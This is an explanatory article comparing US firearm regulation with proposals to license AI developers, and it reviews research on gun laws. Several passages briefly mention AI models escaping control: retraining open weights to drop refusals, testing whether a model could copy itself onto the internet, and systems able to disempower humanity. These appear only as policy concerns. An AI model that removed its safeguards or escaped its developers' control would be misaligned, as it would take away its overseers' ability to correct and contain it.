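# Gun-control analogies for regulating AI developers

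## How are guns regulated, and who plays the matching parts in AI?

Gun-control analogies compare artificial intelligence (AI) with firearms to argue about how governments should treat the companies that build AI. Some people conclude that an AI company should need a license, as a gun maker does, and should check its customers, as a gun dealer must. Others argue that only the person who misuses a tool deserves blame, or that ordinary people should have the kind of access to powerful AI that Americans have to guns. The analogies usually refer to US federal law, which strictly regulates some steps between the factory and the owner and leaves others unregulated.

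### One pistol, from factory to owner

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires anyone "engaged in the business" of making, importing or dealing in guns to have a federal license, which the government can refuse or withdraw. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), a Justice Department agency, issues the licenses and inspects the holders. The requirements for getting a license, listed in *Firearms* (Cohen and Long, 2025), are modest, and none concerns the design of the guns. An applicant must be at least 21, have business premises, supply fingerprints and a photograph, comply with state and local law, and not belong to any group that federal law bars from having guns.

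ATF rarely revokes licenses. In fiscal year 2023 it made 8,689 inspections among about 132,000 licensees and revoked 170 licenses. It can revoke a license only for a willful violation, such as skipping a background check or falsifying records.

The maker must also mark each pistol with a serial number. ATF's regulation, *Identification of firearms and armor piercing ammunition by licensed manufacturers*, requires the number to be on the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism and legally counts as a gun by itself. The marking must be at least 0.003 inch deep, and a maker may not use the same number twice. If police find the pistol at a crime scene, ATF can ask the maker which dealer received it and then ask that dealer who the buyer was.

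Those sales records stay with the businesses. *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024), a report by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes four provisions that forbid a national registry of most guns. One of them requires the FBI to destroy an approved buyer's identifying details within 24 hours. When a dealer closes, its records go to ATF. ATF held nearly 921 million of these records in November 2021, but its staff cannot search them electronically by name. A trace through these records therefore ends at the first retail buyer.

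That buyer has to pass a background check, a search of records to see whether the law bars the purchase. The Brady Act of 1993 requires one for every sale by a licensed dealer to an unlicensed customer. The customer fills in a form, swearing that they are the actual buyer and are not barred from buying, and the dealer contacts the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System. The answer is usually "proceed" or "denied". Sometimes it is "delayed", and if no final answer arrives within three business days, the dealer may hand over the pistol anyway unless state law forbids it. The system has processed more than 500 million checks since 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Gun Policy* (2025).

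Federal law bars nine classes of people:

- people with a conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- fugitives
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- people with certain mental health rulings or commitments on record
- immigrants without legal status and many temporary visitors
- people with a dishonorable discharge from the military
- people who have renounced US citizenship
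- people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders
- people with a conviction for a domestic-violence misdemeanor

Nobody asks the buyer for a reason to own a gun or for proof of training. The list of people barred from having guns is also shrinking slightly. In June 2026, in *United States v. Hemani*, the Supreme Court ruled for a man whom prosecutors had charged solely because he kept a gun and used marijuana about every other day. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026) notes that the ruling is narrow and leaves room to prosecute users the government can show are dangerous.

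If the owner then sells the pistol to someone else in the same state, and is not in the business of selling guns, federal law requires no license, record or check. Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, counts 22 states that require checks on some or all private sales. People have disputed for years where a hobby ends and a business begins. In 2022 Congress extended the dealer's license requirement to anyone who sells guns "to predominantly earn a profit", and in 2024 ATF issued a detailed rule on who met that description. The Justice Department expected the rule to bring about 23,000 more sellers into the licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Firearms Dealers "Engaged in the Business"* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked the rule's enforcement in June 2026. ATF wants to withdraw most of the rule, saying that it produced no increase in licenses or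 checks. According to ATF's *Repeal* page, the withdrawal was still a proposal in mid-November.

People who build their own guns bypass the chain. Federal law has long let them do so for personal use without a serial number. ATF issued a rule to bring kits and unfinished parts under the ordinary requirements, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025 as within the agency's powers. A federal court in Texas has since held the rule unconstitutional, according to NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. By contrast, Giffords' *Gun Law Trendwatch* (2026) reports that Maine and Virginia passed laws this year requiring serial numbers on all guns.

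### Stricter rules for some weapons and some states

Machine guns fall under a much stricter law, the National Firearms Act of 1934, which also covers silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and devices such as grenades. Congress was reacting to the gangland killings of the time, and ATF's *National Firearms Act* page says the purpose was to curtail, if not prohibit, the trade in these weapons. To do that, the law imposed a $200 tax on each transfer, which was then the average price of a machine gun, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Firearms Act and P.L. 119-21* (2025). Each weapon also goes into a central federal registry, which Congress forbids for ordinary pistols. Since May 19, 1986, civilians have been able to acquire only machine guns that were lawfully registered before that date, so the legal supply can't grow.

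Part of this regime is now in doubt. In 2025 Congress cut the tax to zero for silencers and short-barreled guns, and in August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that without the tax, the duty to register them had no constitutional basis. Diaz (2026) explains in *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* that the ruling covers only the plaintiffs. The gun-rights lawyer Halbrook (2026) notes in *$0 Tax Left NFA with No Constitutional Basis* that machine guns are still taxed and fall outside the ruling.

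States can add to the federal minimum. By Giffords' count, thirteen have enacted permit-to-purchase laws, which require buyers to get a permit before buying at least some guns. In Hawaii, the buyer applies to the county police chief and waits at least 14 days for a permit. A handgun permit covers one gun and expires after ten days. Illinois, Massachusetts and New York require gun owners to hold a license for as long as they own the gun, though New York exempts most long guns. Illinois police must also keep checking license holders against criminal and court records, so a person who passed the first check can lose the license years later.

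Great Britain applies something like the Illinois model nationwide. With small exceptions, such as antiques, anyone who wants to keep a rifle or shotgun needs a certificate from the police. An applicant for a rifle has to show a good reason, such as target shooting or pest control. The police check the applicant's character, medical history and plans for storing the gun, and the certificate expires after five years. Civilians can't own most handguns, while US federal law lets an American with a clean record buy a pistol without a certificate.

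### The parties in AI

The AI models discussed here are very large files of numbers called weights or parameters. A *developer* produces the file by training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model predicts or answers well. Training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, mostly from specialized chips. Developers often rent it from a *cloud provider*, a company that owns data centers. A *deployer* offers the model to the public, perhaps inside a chatbot or a tool for programmers, and a *user* gives it tasks. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT.

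What the user receives depends on how the company releases the model. With a *hosted* model, the file stays in the data center, where the model runs on users' requests and sends back answers. The company can log the exchange, refuse the request, close the account, or change the model for everybody overnight. With *open weights*, anyone can download the file, run it on their own machines, and modify it, including by training it to drop its refusals. Microsoft released its Phi-4 model this way, with a license for commercial use, as Lazzaro (2025) reported in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

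The two chains line up roughly as follows.

| Guns | AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Developer | A pistol does one predictable thing. A developer cannot foresee everything a model will produce. |
| Dealer | Deployer | The dealer's part ends at the sale. The deployer of a hosted model handles every single request. |
| Supplier of machine tools (a distant match) | Cloud provider | A gun maker can buy its tools outright. A developer that rents compute depends on the provider every day. |
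| Owner | User | One person fires a gun at a time. One hosted model can serve millions of people at once. |
| Handover at the counter | Opening an account, or downloading weights | A hosted model never changes hands. A download makes a new copy and leaves the original where it was. |
| Serial number and sales records | Account records and logs | Logs can show what a user did, which no gun record can. A downloaded copy need send no logs back. |
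| Background check | Know-your-customer rule (a duty to establish who customers are before serving them) | Gun dealers have an official list of barred classes to check against. AI companies have no equivalent list for users. |
| Private resale | Passing on a copy of open weights | The person who passes on a copy still has one. |
| Machine gun | Frontier model | The law defines a machine gun by its mechanism, which stays put. The frontier moves every few months. |

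Federal gun law focuses on the moment when a licensed dealer hands a gun to a stranger and loses control of it. The deployer of a hosted model never hands the model over. It is more like a shooting range that rents out pistols by the hour, where staff can watch customers and take the guns back. Releasing a model's weights is something like a handover, but unlike a pistol, the weights can be copied any number of times after a single download.

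A gun dealer who makes a mistake arms one person, while a developer that ships a flawed safeguard in a hosted model ships it to every user on the same day, but can repair it for all of them just as quickly. AI developers also understand their products less well than gun makers do. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told Lazzaro that researchers cannot predict what these systems will produce, and that techniques for keeping them safe are "still much too limited and brittle".

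### How an argument by analogy works

None of these mismatches automatically defeats a comparison. An argument by analogy starts from a known case, here guns, where some feature justifies a rule. If AI shares that feature, a similar rule should apply to AI unless some other difference gets in the way. The shared feature has to be the one that justified the rule. Guns and AI models are both profitable products, for example, but profitability is not why legislatures require background checks for guns.

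US courts make this kind of comparison in public, since the Supreme Court now tests modern gun laws against historical ones, looking chiefly at *why* and *how* each law restricts people. In *Hemani* the government compared the ban on drug users having guns with early American laws against "habitual drunkards". Both concern people who take intoxicating substances, but the Court found that the old laws dealt with people whom drink had left practically incapable of running their own affairs. It also found that those laws served mainly to curb vice and idleness and keep public order, while the modern ban aims to prevent violence. The old laws generally gave a person some kind of legal process first, which the modern ban does not. A similar comparison had succeeded in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), where the Court compared the ban on people under domestic-violence restraining orders having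 guns with old laws that restrained people who had threatened others. All of those laws depended on a judge's finding that the particular person was a threat.

The same two questions apply to AI. Congress created the 1934 registry because it believed that a narrow class of weapons played an outsized part in crime. A proposal for a similar federal registry of frontier models would therefore need evidence that these models pose some special danger, not just that they are powerful. As for how it would operate, a registry of machine guns works because each gun is a single object with a single keeper. That is roughly true of a hosted frontier model, but not of one that thousands of people have downloaded.

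### Three uses of the comparison

People use "AI is like guns" to support at least three claims, and much of the confusion in these debates comes from treating them as one.

One use of the analogy is to justify control before any harm occurs. The relevant gun laws are licenses, background checks and registries, which depend on a dangerous capability passing through a few businesses that can refuse to supply it. Lazzaro makes a related point about friction. Much of what a chatbot explains is already on the internet, but the chatbot makes it easier to get, and some scientists fear that this could help people without the usual training build biological weapons. A rule that restored some of the difficulty would work roughly like a waiting period or a permit.

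People also use the comparison to assign blame after harm has occurred. In January 2025 police said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas had used ChatGPT in his planning. He had asked about explosives, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Lazzaro likened the ensuing argument over whether the tool's maker bore any responsibility to the one Americans have long had about guns. The analogy rests on the user's free choice, which comes between the product and the injury. The relevant gun law is the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 (PLCAA), which shields gun companies from many lawsuits over their customers' crimes. The analogy fits a hosted model less well, because its deployer is still operating the product while the user misuses it, whereas a gun dealer's involvement would have ended with the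 sale.

Finally, people invoke guns to claim a right of access to AI. They compare it to the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms, because both would give ordinary people a means of protection that does not depend on the state or on a company. The argument fits open-weight models best, since a company can cut off users' access to a model it hosts.

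## Why would AI be regulated like firearms, and do gun laws work?

People who want governments to regulate AI before it does harm usually rely on an argument that also supports gun control. Written out in full, it runs:

1. The technology lets one person do grave harm to others.
2. Nobody can undo that harm.
3. Punishment and damages come too late for the victims, and they fail to deter some of the people who cause the harm.
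4. Controls on who may produce or obtain the technology would prevent a worthwhile share of the harm.
5. Therefore governments should control production or access beforehand.

Premise 4 often goes unstated, but the conclusion needs it. A control that dangerous people can easily get around does little good, however terrible the harm it is meant to prevent.

For guns, the first three premises are hard to dispute when the harm is murder. A killer who expects to die in the attack has little reason to fear prison. But Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues' *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* (2024) reports that 53.9% of the 48,830 Americans who died from gun injuries in 2021 killed themselves. Premise 1 is about harm to others, so a case for gun control that counts these suicides also needs an argument about protecting people during a crisis that may pass.

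For AI, the premises hold for some harms and fail for others. All three would hold if someone used a model's help to release a dangerous virus. They would not all hold if a bank's software wrongly rejected home loans, because the bank could reopen the applications and a court could make it pay. Premise 3 applies especially strongly to developers. A company that releases a risky model early keeps the profits, while strangers suffer most of the harm from a disaster, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

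### Who has argued this about AI?

The Daily Beast paired AI with drugs and guns in the headline of an article published soon after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, but the article doesn't mention guns again. It raises the idea of a US Department of AI that would make sure companies develop and deploy AI safely and fairly. It also quotes two researchers, neither of whom asked for anything like a gun license.

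Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, came closest to premise 3. Kreps pointed to FTX, whose customers had lost billions of dollars before the government acted, but recommended only that officials first learn how the technology works and then apply "light regulatory touches". Baobao Zhang, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, worried that rules written for one sector at a time would miss systems like ChatGPT, which people can use in any sector. Zhang wanted the government to anticipate more powerful general-purpose systems.

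Others have asked for more. Elon Musk had already urged US governors to regulate AI "before it's too late", a plea that a column in Communications of the ACM dismissed as alarmist. The columnist wanted governments to regulate applications of AI but not research, which is a bit like restricting where people carry guns without regulating the factories that make them. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, senators suggested licensing powerful AI systems and creating a federal agency to enforce the licenses. The witnesses, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted at least some of these ideas, according to the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, which opposes them. *The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal posted on an online forum, would require users of advanced AI to hold a licence, as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

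A license for AI developers resembles the federal license for gun makers, while a license for AI users resembles a state permit to buy a gun. The difference matters because nearly all the evidence on premise 4 concerns buyers. Federal licensing of gun makers applies in every state, so researchers can't compare states with and without it.

### How researchers estimate the effect of a gun law

Comparing a state's murder rate before and after a new law provides little evidence of the law's effect. Gun killings fell across much of the United States in the mid-1990s, so almost any gun law from those years would look like a success. Researchers need to estimate what would have happened in the same state without the law, and the synthetic control method does this using data from other states.

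Connecticut, which began requiring a permit to buy a handgun in 1995, shows how it works. Researchers collect many years of death rates for Connecticut and for states that had no such law. A computer program then looks for a set of weights, none below zero and adding up to 1, that makes the weighted average of the other states follow Connecticut's rate as closely as possible *before* 1995. Usually it also tries to match things like poverty and the age of the population. The researchers keep those weights fixed and follow the blend, the "synthetic Connecticut", through the years after the law. The estimated effect in any year is:

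effect = Connecticut's rate − (weight 1 × state 1's rate + weight 2 × state 2's rate + …)

In an invented example, the blend is 70% of a state with 5 gun homicides per 100,000 people and 30% of a state with 10, so its rate is 6.5. If the real Connecticut has a rate of 5.2, the estimated effect is a 20% reduction.

To see whether luck could explain such a gap, researchers run a placebo test. They pretend that each of the other states passed the law and repeat the calculation. If many of those states show gaps as large as Connecticut's, the result is probably luck. Even if Connecticut's gap is the largest, luck alone would put it first one time in 40 when there are 39 comparison states. Researchers also look at an outcome that the law should not affect, such as killings without a gun. If those fell too, that would suggest that something other than the law was reducing killings.

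Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022) reviewed 17 studies that used the method in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*. They explain that a gap between the real state and the blend of other states used for comparison shows the law's effect only if the two matched closely over a long period beforehand and no other gun policy changed during the study. The second condition is hard to meet in a country that often changes its gun laws.

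### Permits to buy a gun

The best-known estimate comes from a 2015 study by Rudolph and colleagues, who compared Connecticut with a blend drawn from 39 other states, using data through 2005. They found that Connecticut's permit law was associated with a 40% reduction in gun homicides.

Critics objected almost at once. The Independent explained that the synthetic Connecticut was mostly Rhode Island, with some Maryland and traces of other states. In *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?*, VerBruggen (2015) pointed out that Rhode Island had an odd spike in crime, which would have made the real Connecticut look good by comparison. The gun industry's trade association, NSSF (2015), called it "wildly implausible" that one modest law could cause a 40% drop. The law required buyers to apply in person and take a safety course, and NSSF argued that criminals don't follow such rules.

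The critics were right to question the size of the effect. Using data through 2017, McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues estimated a 28% reduction in gun homicides in *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*. Even that figure may include the effect of another Connecticut law, which in 1999 began letting police seize guns from people judged dangerous.

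NSSF's argument about criminals is weaker, because a permit law can make other people less willing to supply criminals even if criminals ignore it. An honest private seller can ask to see a permit. A straw buyer, who has a clean record and buys a gun for somebody else, has to apply to the police in their own name. Maryland adopted a permit law in 2013. Doucette and colleagues cite a later survey of people with experience of Baltimore's underground gun market, in which 40% said that guns had become harder to find.

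Missouri did the opposite in 2007, repealing a long-standing permit requirement. McCourt and colleagues estimated that gun homicides then rose by 47% and gun suicides by 24%, compared with a synthetic Missouri. This is harder to dismiss than a second success story would be, because conditions peculiar to Connecticut or Rhode Island in the 1990s cannot explain a rise in Missouri a decade later. But Missouri was also loosening other gun laws, and it twice lowered the minimum age for carrying a concealed gun in the years after the repeal.

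Doucette and colleagues studied hospital admissions for nonfatal gun injuries from 2000 to 2016. Compared with what they would have expected without the legal changes, admissions fell by 32.3% in Maryland after it adopted its law and rose by 35.7% in Missouri after the repeal. They found no clear change in Michigan, which in 2012 dropped the permit only for purchases from licensed dealers, who still had to run a federal check.

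Maryland's reduction was the largest in the placebo test, which compared it with 38 other states. Missouri's increase was also the largest in its test, but Missouri had only nine comparison states, so chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. North Carolina alone made up 74% of the synthetic Missouri. However, the Maryland estimate covers only three years after the law, and Maryland's admissions were already drifting downward relative to the synthetic Maryland before the law.

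The evidence on permits is narrower than the number of papers makes it look. Two more studies, *Examining the impacts of firearm purchaser licensing laws on firearm deaths* (2025), about young people, and Oliphant, Crifasi and colleagues' *Association of firearm purchaser licensing laws with intimate partner homicide* (2025), again used Connecticut, Maryland, Missouri and Michigan. The group of researchers is also small. Degli Esposti and colleagues noticed that one academic had co-authored seven of the 17 studies they reviewed.

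*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) covers 48 states, rather than just a handful, from 1976 to 2022. Siegel compared how homicide changed in states that adopted a law with how it changed elsewhere over the same years, adjusting for poverty, imprisonment and other factors. States that required a permit for every gun purchase had 18.3% fewer gun homicides than the model would otherwise predict. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from a 1.9% to a 32.0% reduction. Homicides without a gun showed no clear change, as one would expect if the permits were responsible.

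This is the broadest estimate, and it is less than half the original Connecticut figure. Siegel acknowledges that cause and effect could run the other way, because states where gun homicide is already low or falling may be more likely to pass permit laws.

### Background checks without a permit

Laws that extend background checks to private sales, without requiring a permit, have done worse in these studies. In 1991, California introduced such a law and banned gun purchases by people convicted of violent misdemeanors. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues compared California with a blend drawn from 32 states, using data from 1981 to 2000, and found no significant change in gun homicides or gun suicides. In Siegel's analysis, background checks alone were associated with a 3.7% increase in gun homicides, but the interval runs from a 5.3% reduction to a 13.6% increase, so the data are consistent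 with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect.

The newest study is Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues' *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (2026). They reasoned that earlier researchers might have missed an effect because killings are too rare, so they counted gun robberies and gun assaults instead. Across Colorado, Delaware, Oregon, Vermont and Washington, the average estimated effect per 100,000 people was 0.5 more gun robberies (with an interval from 9.7 fewer to 8.4 more) and 0.4 more gun assaults (from 8.7 fewer to 10.9 more).

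The interval is wide enough that the checks could have reduced gun robberies by nearly a third, given the average of roughly 30 per 100,000 people that the study's measures of fit imply. Robberies and assaults varied so much from year to year that counting more of them hardly made the estimates more precise. Police data were also poor, with more than 60% of the figures on gun assaults missing for one state.

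But there are good reasons why the effect might be small. Many people don't comply. In a 2019 survey that Charbonneau and colleagues cite, 22% of gun owners in states that require checks had obtained their latest gun without one. In Colorado and Washington, the new laws did not detectably increase the number of checks, and opponents in Washington held a rally under the slogan "I will not comply". Some people who pass a check go on to commit crimes, while others steal guns or use straw buyers.

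Siegel suggests that permits might work better because applicants usually have to deal directly with the police, who search state records. That search is more likely than a federal one to turn up restraining orders and minor violent offenses.

### Australia's 1996 reform

Australia's reform went further than any US state's. After a 1996 massacre in Tasmania, the government banned many semi-automatic guns and bought back and destroyed about 650,000 weapons within a year. It also required owners to register their guns and to sell or transfer them only through licensed dealers.

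Supporters point to the decline in gun violence after the reform. *Trauma Surgeons' Perspective on Gun Violence and a Review of the Literature* reports that gun homicides fell from 0.57 to 0.27 per 100,000 people, and that there were 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the reform and none afterwards. These figures are often cited in this debate, but they are before-and-after comparisons and have the weakness already described.

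Langmann (2025), in *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"*, reviewed eleven Australian studies and concluded that most found no benefit. Even Chapman and colleagues, whose work supporters often cite, found no statistically significant link between Australia's gun reform and gun homicide. They found a faster decline in gun suicides, but suicides by other methods declined at the same time, so something else may have been responsible. *Declines in the Lethality of Suicide Attempts Explain the Decline* adds that suicide attempts with guns were already falling before the buyback. Langmann gives most weight to a 2018 study by Gilmour and colleagues because it used comparison groups to account for other influences. That study found no detectable effect on homicide or suicide.

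Langmann's list leaves out a synthetic control study by Bartos and colleagues, which compared Australia with a blend drawn from 28 countries. They found a significant reduction in homicide and none in suicide, almost the reverse of Chapman's pattern. Researchers disagree even about which type of death fell, so the safest conclusion is that the reform's effect on ordinary gun deaths is unsettled.

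The drop in mass shootings from 13 to none looks like stronger evidence, but Langmann objects that six of the 13 were sprees in which the killer shot two or three people at a time, which any gun would have allowed. In five of the other seven, the killer used a type of gun that the reform did not ban. That leaves two shootings that the ban might have prevented. If Australia could expect two such shootings in 18 years, it would have about a one-in-seven chance of seeing none in the next 18 by luck alone. Langmann also counts four more mass shootings since the studies that reported none.

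This objection treats the ban as the whole reform, but registration and the end of private sales might have kept some of those killers from getting a gun of any type. Still, the exercise shows that a dramatic count may include few events that a law could have stopped.

### RAND's review of the research

The US research organization RAND published the fifth and last planned edition of its review of gun-policy research in January (RAND, 2026). This edition covers 18 types of law and 207 studies, up from 67 studies in the first. RAND grades the evidence for each effect. The top grade is "supportive", followed by "moderate" and "limited".

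*What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) lists the main grades. Laws that make owners store guns safely away from children earn the top grade, for reducing suicides, accidents and homicides among the young. There is moderate evidence that background checks by licensed dealers reduce gun homicides, and that checks on private sales reduce homicides overall. The evidence for permit laws is limited, although RAND says its confidence in them has grown.

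The grades rate the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Permits do well in the studies above but rank below private-sale checks here because permit studies repeatedly examine the same few states. Findings on private-sale checks conflict. The checks do badly in the studies above, but Charbonneau and colleagues mention four multi-state studies that found less homicide where the checks existed.

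Gun-rights advocates reject the review altogether. In *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, Williams argues that its conclusions were predictable because Laura and John Arnold, philanthropists Williams considers anti-gun, have funded the project since 2018. RAND openly names their organization, Arnold Ventures, as the funder. The funding is a good reason to check the work, but funder bias doesn't easily explain some of the results. RAND is also listed among the institutions behind the 2026 null result on background checks, along with Johns Hopkins University, where several of the leading permit researchers work.

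Premise 4 is therefore probably true of some gun laws. Permit laws seem to prevent some gun homicides, perhaps between a few percent and a third, while checks at the point of sale may prevent few or none when many people avoid them. A law's details and enforcement apparently matter more than whether people call it gun control. Safe-storage laws have the strongest evidence, but the deaths they prevent are mostly among children and young people in the home, which premise 1 mostly leaves out.

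### What carries over to AI?

Researchers could learn this much because gun deaths are common, officials record where each one happens, and states have different laws. Even with 2,256 yearly observations of states, covering hundreds of thousands of deaths, Siegel's estimate for permits only narrowly excludes zero.

The AI harms that best fit the argument for control have none of these advantages. Nobody has yet caused a pandemic with a model's help. As a purely hypothetical example, if such a catastrophe happened on average once every 20 years without licensing, and licensing halved the risk, the chance of none in 20 years would be 37% without licensing and 61% with it. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that licensing halves the risk or does nothing would, after 20 years without a catastrophe, be only 62% confident that it worked.

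This problem already arises with mass shootings, which are so rare that the statistics can look the same whether or not a law works. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada*, an earlier study by Langmann, covers 1974 to 2020 and found no detectable drop in mass shootings after Canada introduced licensing, waiting periods and other controls. RAND found the evidence on mass shootings inconclusive for most laws, largely because the events are so rare.

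If a government licensed AI developers and no catastrophe followed, that would not prove either that licensing had worked or that it was unnecessary. For catastrophic risks, premise 4 has to rest on other evidence, such as whether models give novices real help with dangerous tasks and whether testers can get past the controls. Gun research can't provide that evidence. It also offers little evidence about licensing developers, since none of the 17 studies that Degli Esposti and colleagues reviewed covered licenses for gun makers or dealers.

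Some AI harms are common enough to count, and fraud is the clearest case. Banks, police and consumer agencies receive many reports of it, usually with a date, a place and a sum of money. If one country required companies to identify their customers before offering voice cloning, researchers could compare its losses from phone scams with those of a blend of similar countries, as Bartos and colleagues did for Australian homicides. Theft of paper checks, where cloned voices are little use, could serve as the comparison that killings without a gun provide for gun laws. Cyberattacks can also be counted, through insurance claims and the reports that companies file after a breach, although many victims prefer not to disclose them.

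Several things would make such studies harder than the gun studies:

- Victims report fewer of these crimes. In figures that Charbonneau and colleagues cite, Americans reported about 73% of gun crimes to the police but only 31% of property crimes.
- A police report usually says whether the attacker had a gun. A fraud victim may never know whether the voice on the phone came from a model.
- The offender and the victim are often in different countries, so a rule that stopped local offenders might barely change the number of local victims.
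- Models improve within months, so the harm that a law was meant to reduce may have changed before researchers have enough data.

Governments also tend to adopt several rules at once. Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, write that researchers often study gun laws in bundles because they struggle to separate the effects of individual laws. One common shortcut is to add up a state's gun laws into a single score, which treats very different laws as interchangeable. Researchers would be tempted to take the same shortcut with an AI law that combined licenses, customer checks and safety tests.

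A more practical approach is to measure the steps between a law and the harm. Gun researchers have counted how many background checks dealers run and asked people in Baltimore how hard it was to find a gun. For AI, officials could have testers try to open accounts under false names, or track what criminals pay for stolen access to a model. These measurements would show fairly quickly whether a control was changing anything, even when the harm was too rare to count.

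Even if a rule reduced common crimes, that would be weak evidence that it could prevent catastrophes. Charbonneau and colleagues suspect that background checks have less effect on violent criminals because those criminals are more likely to get their guns illegally. A customer check might likewise stop thousands of casual fraudsters, who can move on to an easier scheme, but fail to stop one patient person determined to build a weapon.

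## What would a license for AI developers require?

To license a gun maker, ATF asks who will run the business and what records it will keep. People who want to license AI developers would give a regulator the harder job of judging whether a model is safe and whether the company is training it safely. No US law yet requires such a license. In June 2026, however, a government order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and the company had to satisfy officials before it could bring them back.

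### The early proposals

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. Companies would have to meet safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and undergo audits by independent experts. Altman thought a licensing threshold based on the amount of compute would be easiest to write into law, but he preferred one based on what a model can do.

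The senators who led that hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation in September 2023. It would require developers to get a license from an independent oversight body if they make sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. Licensees would have to manage risks, test models before release, keep control of their data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and punish violations, and victims could sue. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model at the time, but anyone can now download a better one, so a licensing threshold set at that level would also cover models far less capable than today's best.

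A license can cover the release of a model, its training, or both. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested licensing deployment and "potentially" development. A deployment license lets testers examine a finished model. But thieves can steal a model before its release, and the developer's staff may already be using it. Only a development license would give a regulator a say before those dangers arise.

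The trigger in *Frontier AI Regulation* is a model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. Nobody can reliably predict which models will have them, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained on a very large amount of compute and refining the definition later. They admitted that it was still too imprecise for a regulator to use. A licensed developer would have to do at least four things:

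- assess the model's risks, including whether anyone can control it
- let outside experts examine it
- let the results decide whether and how to release it
- repeat the assessment when new information appears after release

A supervisory authority could penalize companies that failed to comply.

Staged approval would be stricter, because a regulator would have to approve each model and not just the company. The developer would need permission before a large training run and again before release, based on test results each time. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, concluded that a simple version would fit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate the odds of harm.

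*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the London campaign group ControlAI, proposes that a national regulator require licenses for training runs above a compute threshold, for operators of large data centers, and for new applications that extend what an approved model can do. Licensing data centers as well as developers is like licensing the companies that supply a gun maker's machine tools as well as the gun maker. The plan would also ban some work outright, including building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

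New York's *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023), an "advanced artificial intelligence licensing act," would require developers to register and license high-risk systems. A 2025 version has sections on license fees, penalties and injunctions. A group of U.S. senators introduced *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, a bill that would put the new office inside the Commerce Department.

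### What people propose now

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most drastic current proposal in September 2026. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban the development and deployment of AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and of any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

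The penalties are far heavier than anything in the 2023 proposals. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill's definition is its weak point. It includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human-level performance, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Gun law has a similar clause, since a weapon counts as a machine gun if someone can readily restore it to automatic fire. But an examiner can test whether one pull of a gun's trigger fires more than one shot. The bill's phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks" leaves much more room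 for argument than the machine gun definition, which still split the Supreme Court 6–3 in 2024 over bump stocks, devices that help a rifle fire rapidly.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports such an agency and might accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban. Cappelletti thought the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

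Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a narrower law in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Some gun laws impose a similar waiting period, but on the buyer rather than the manufacturer.

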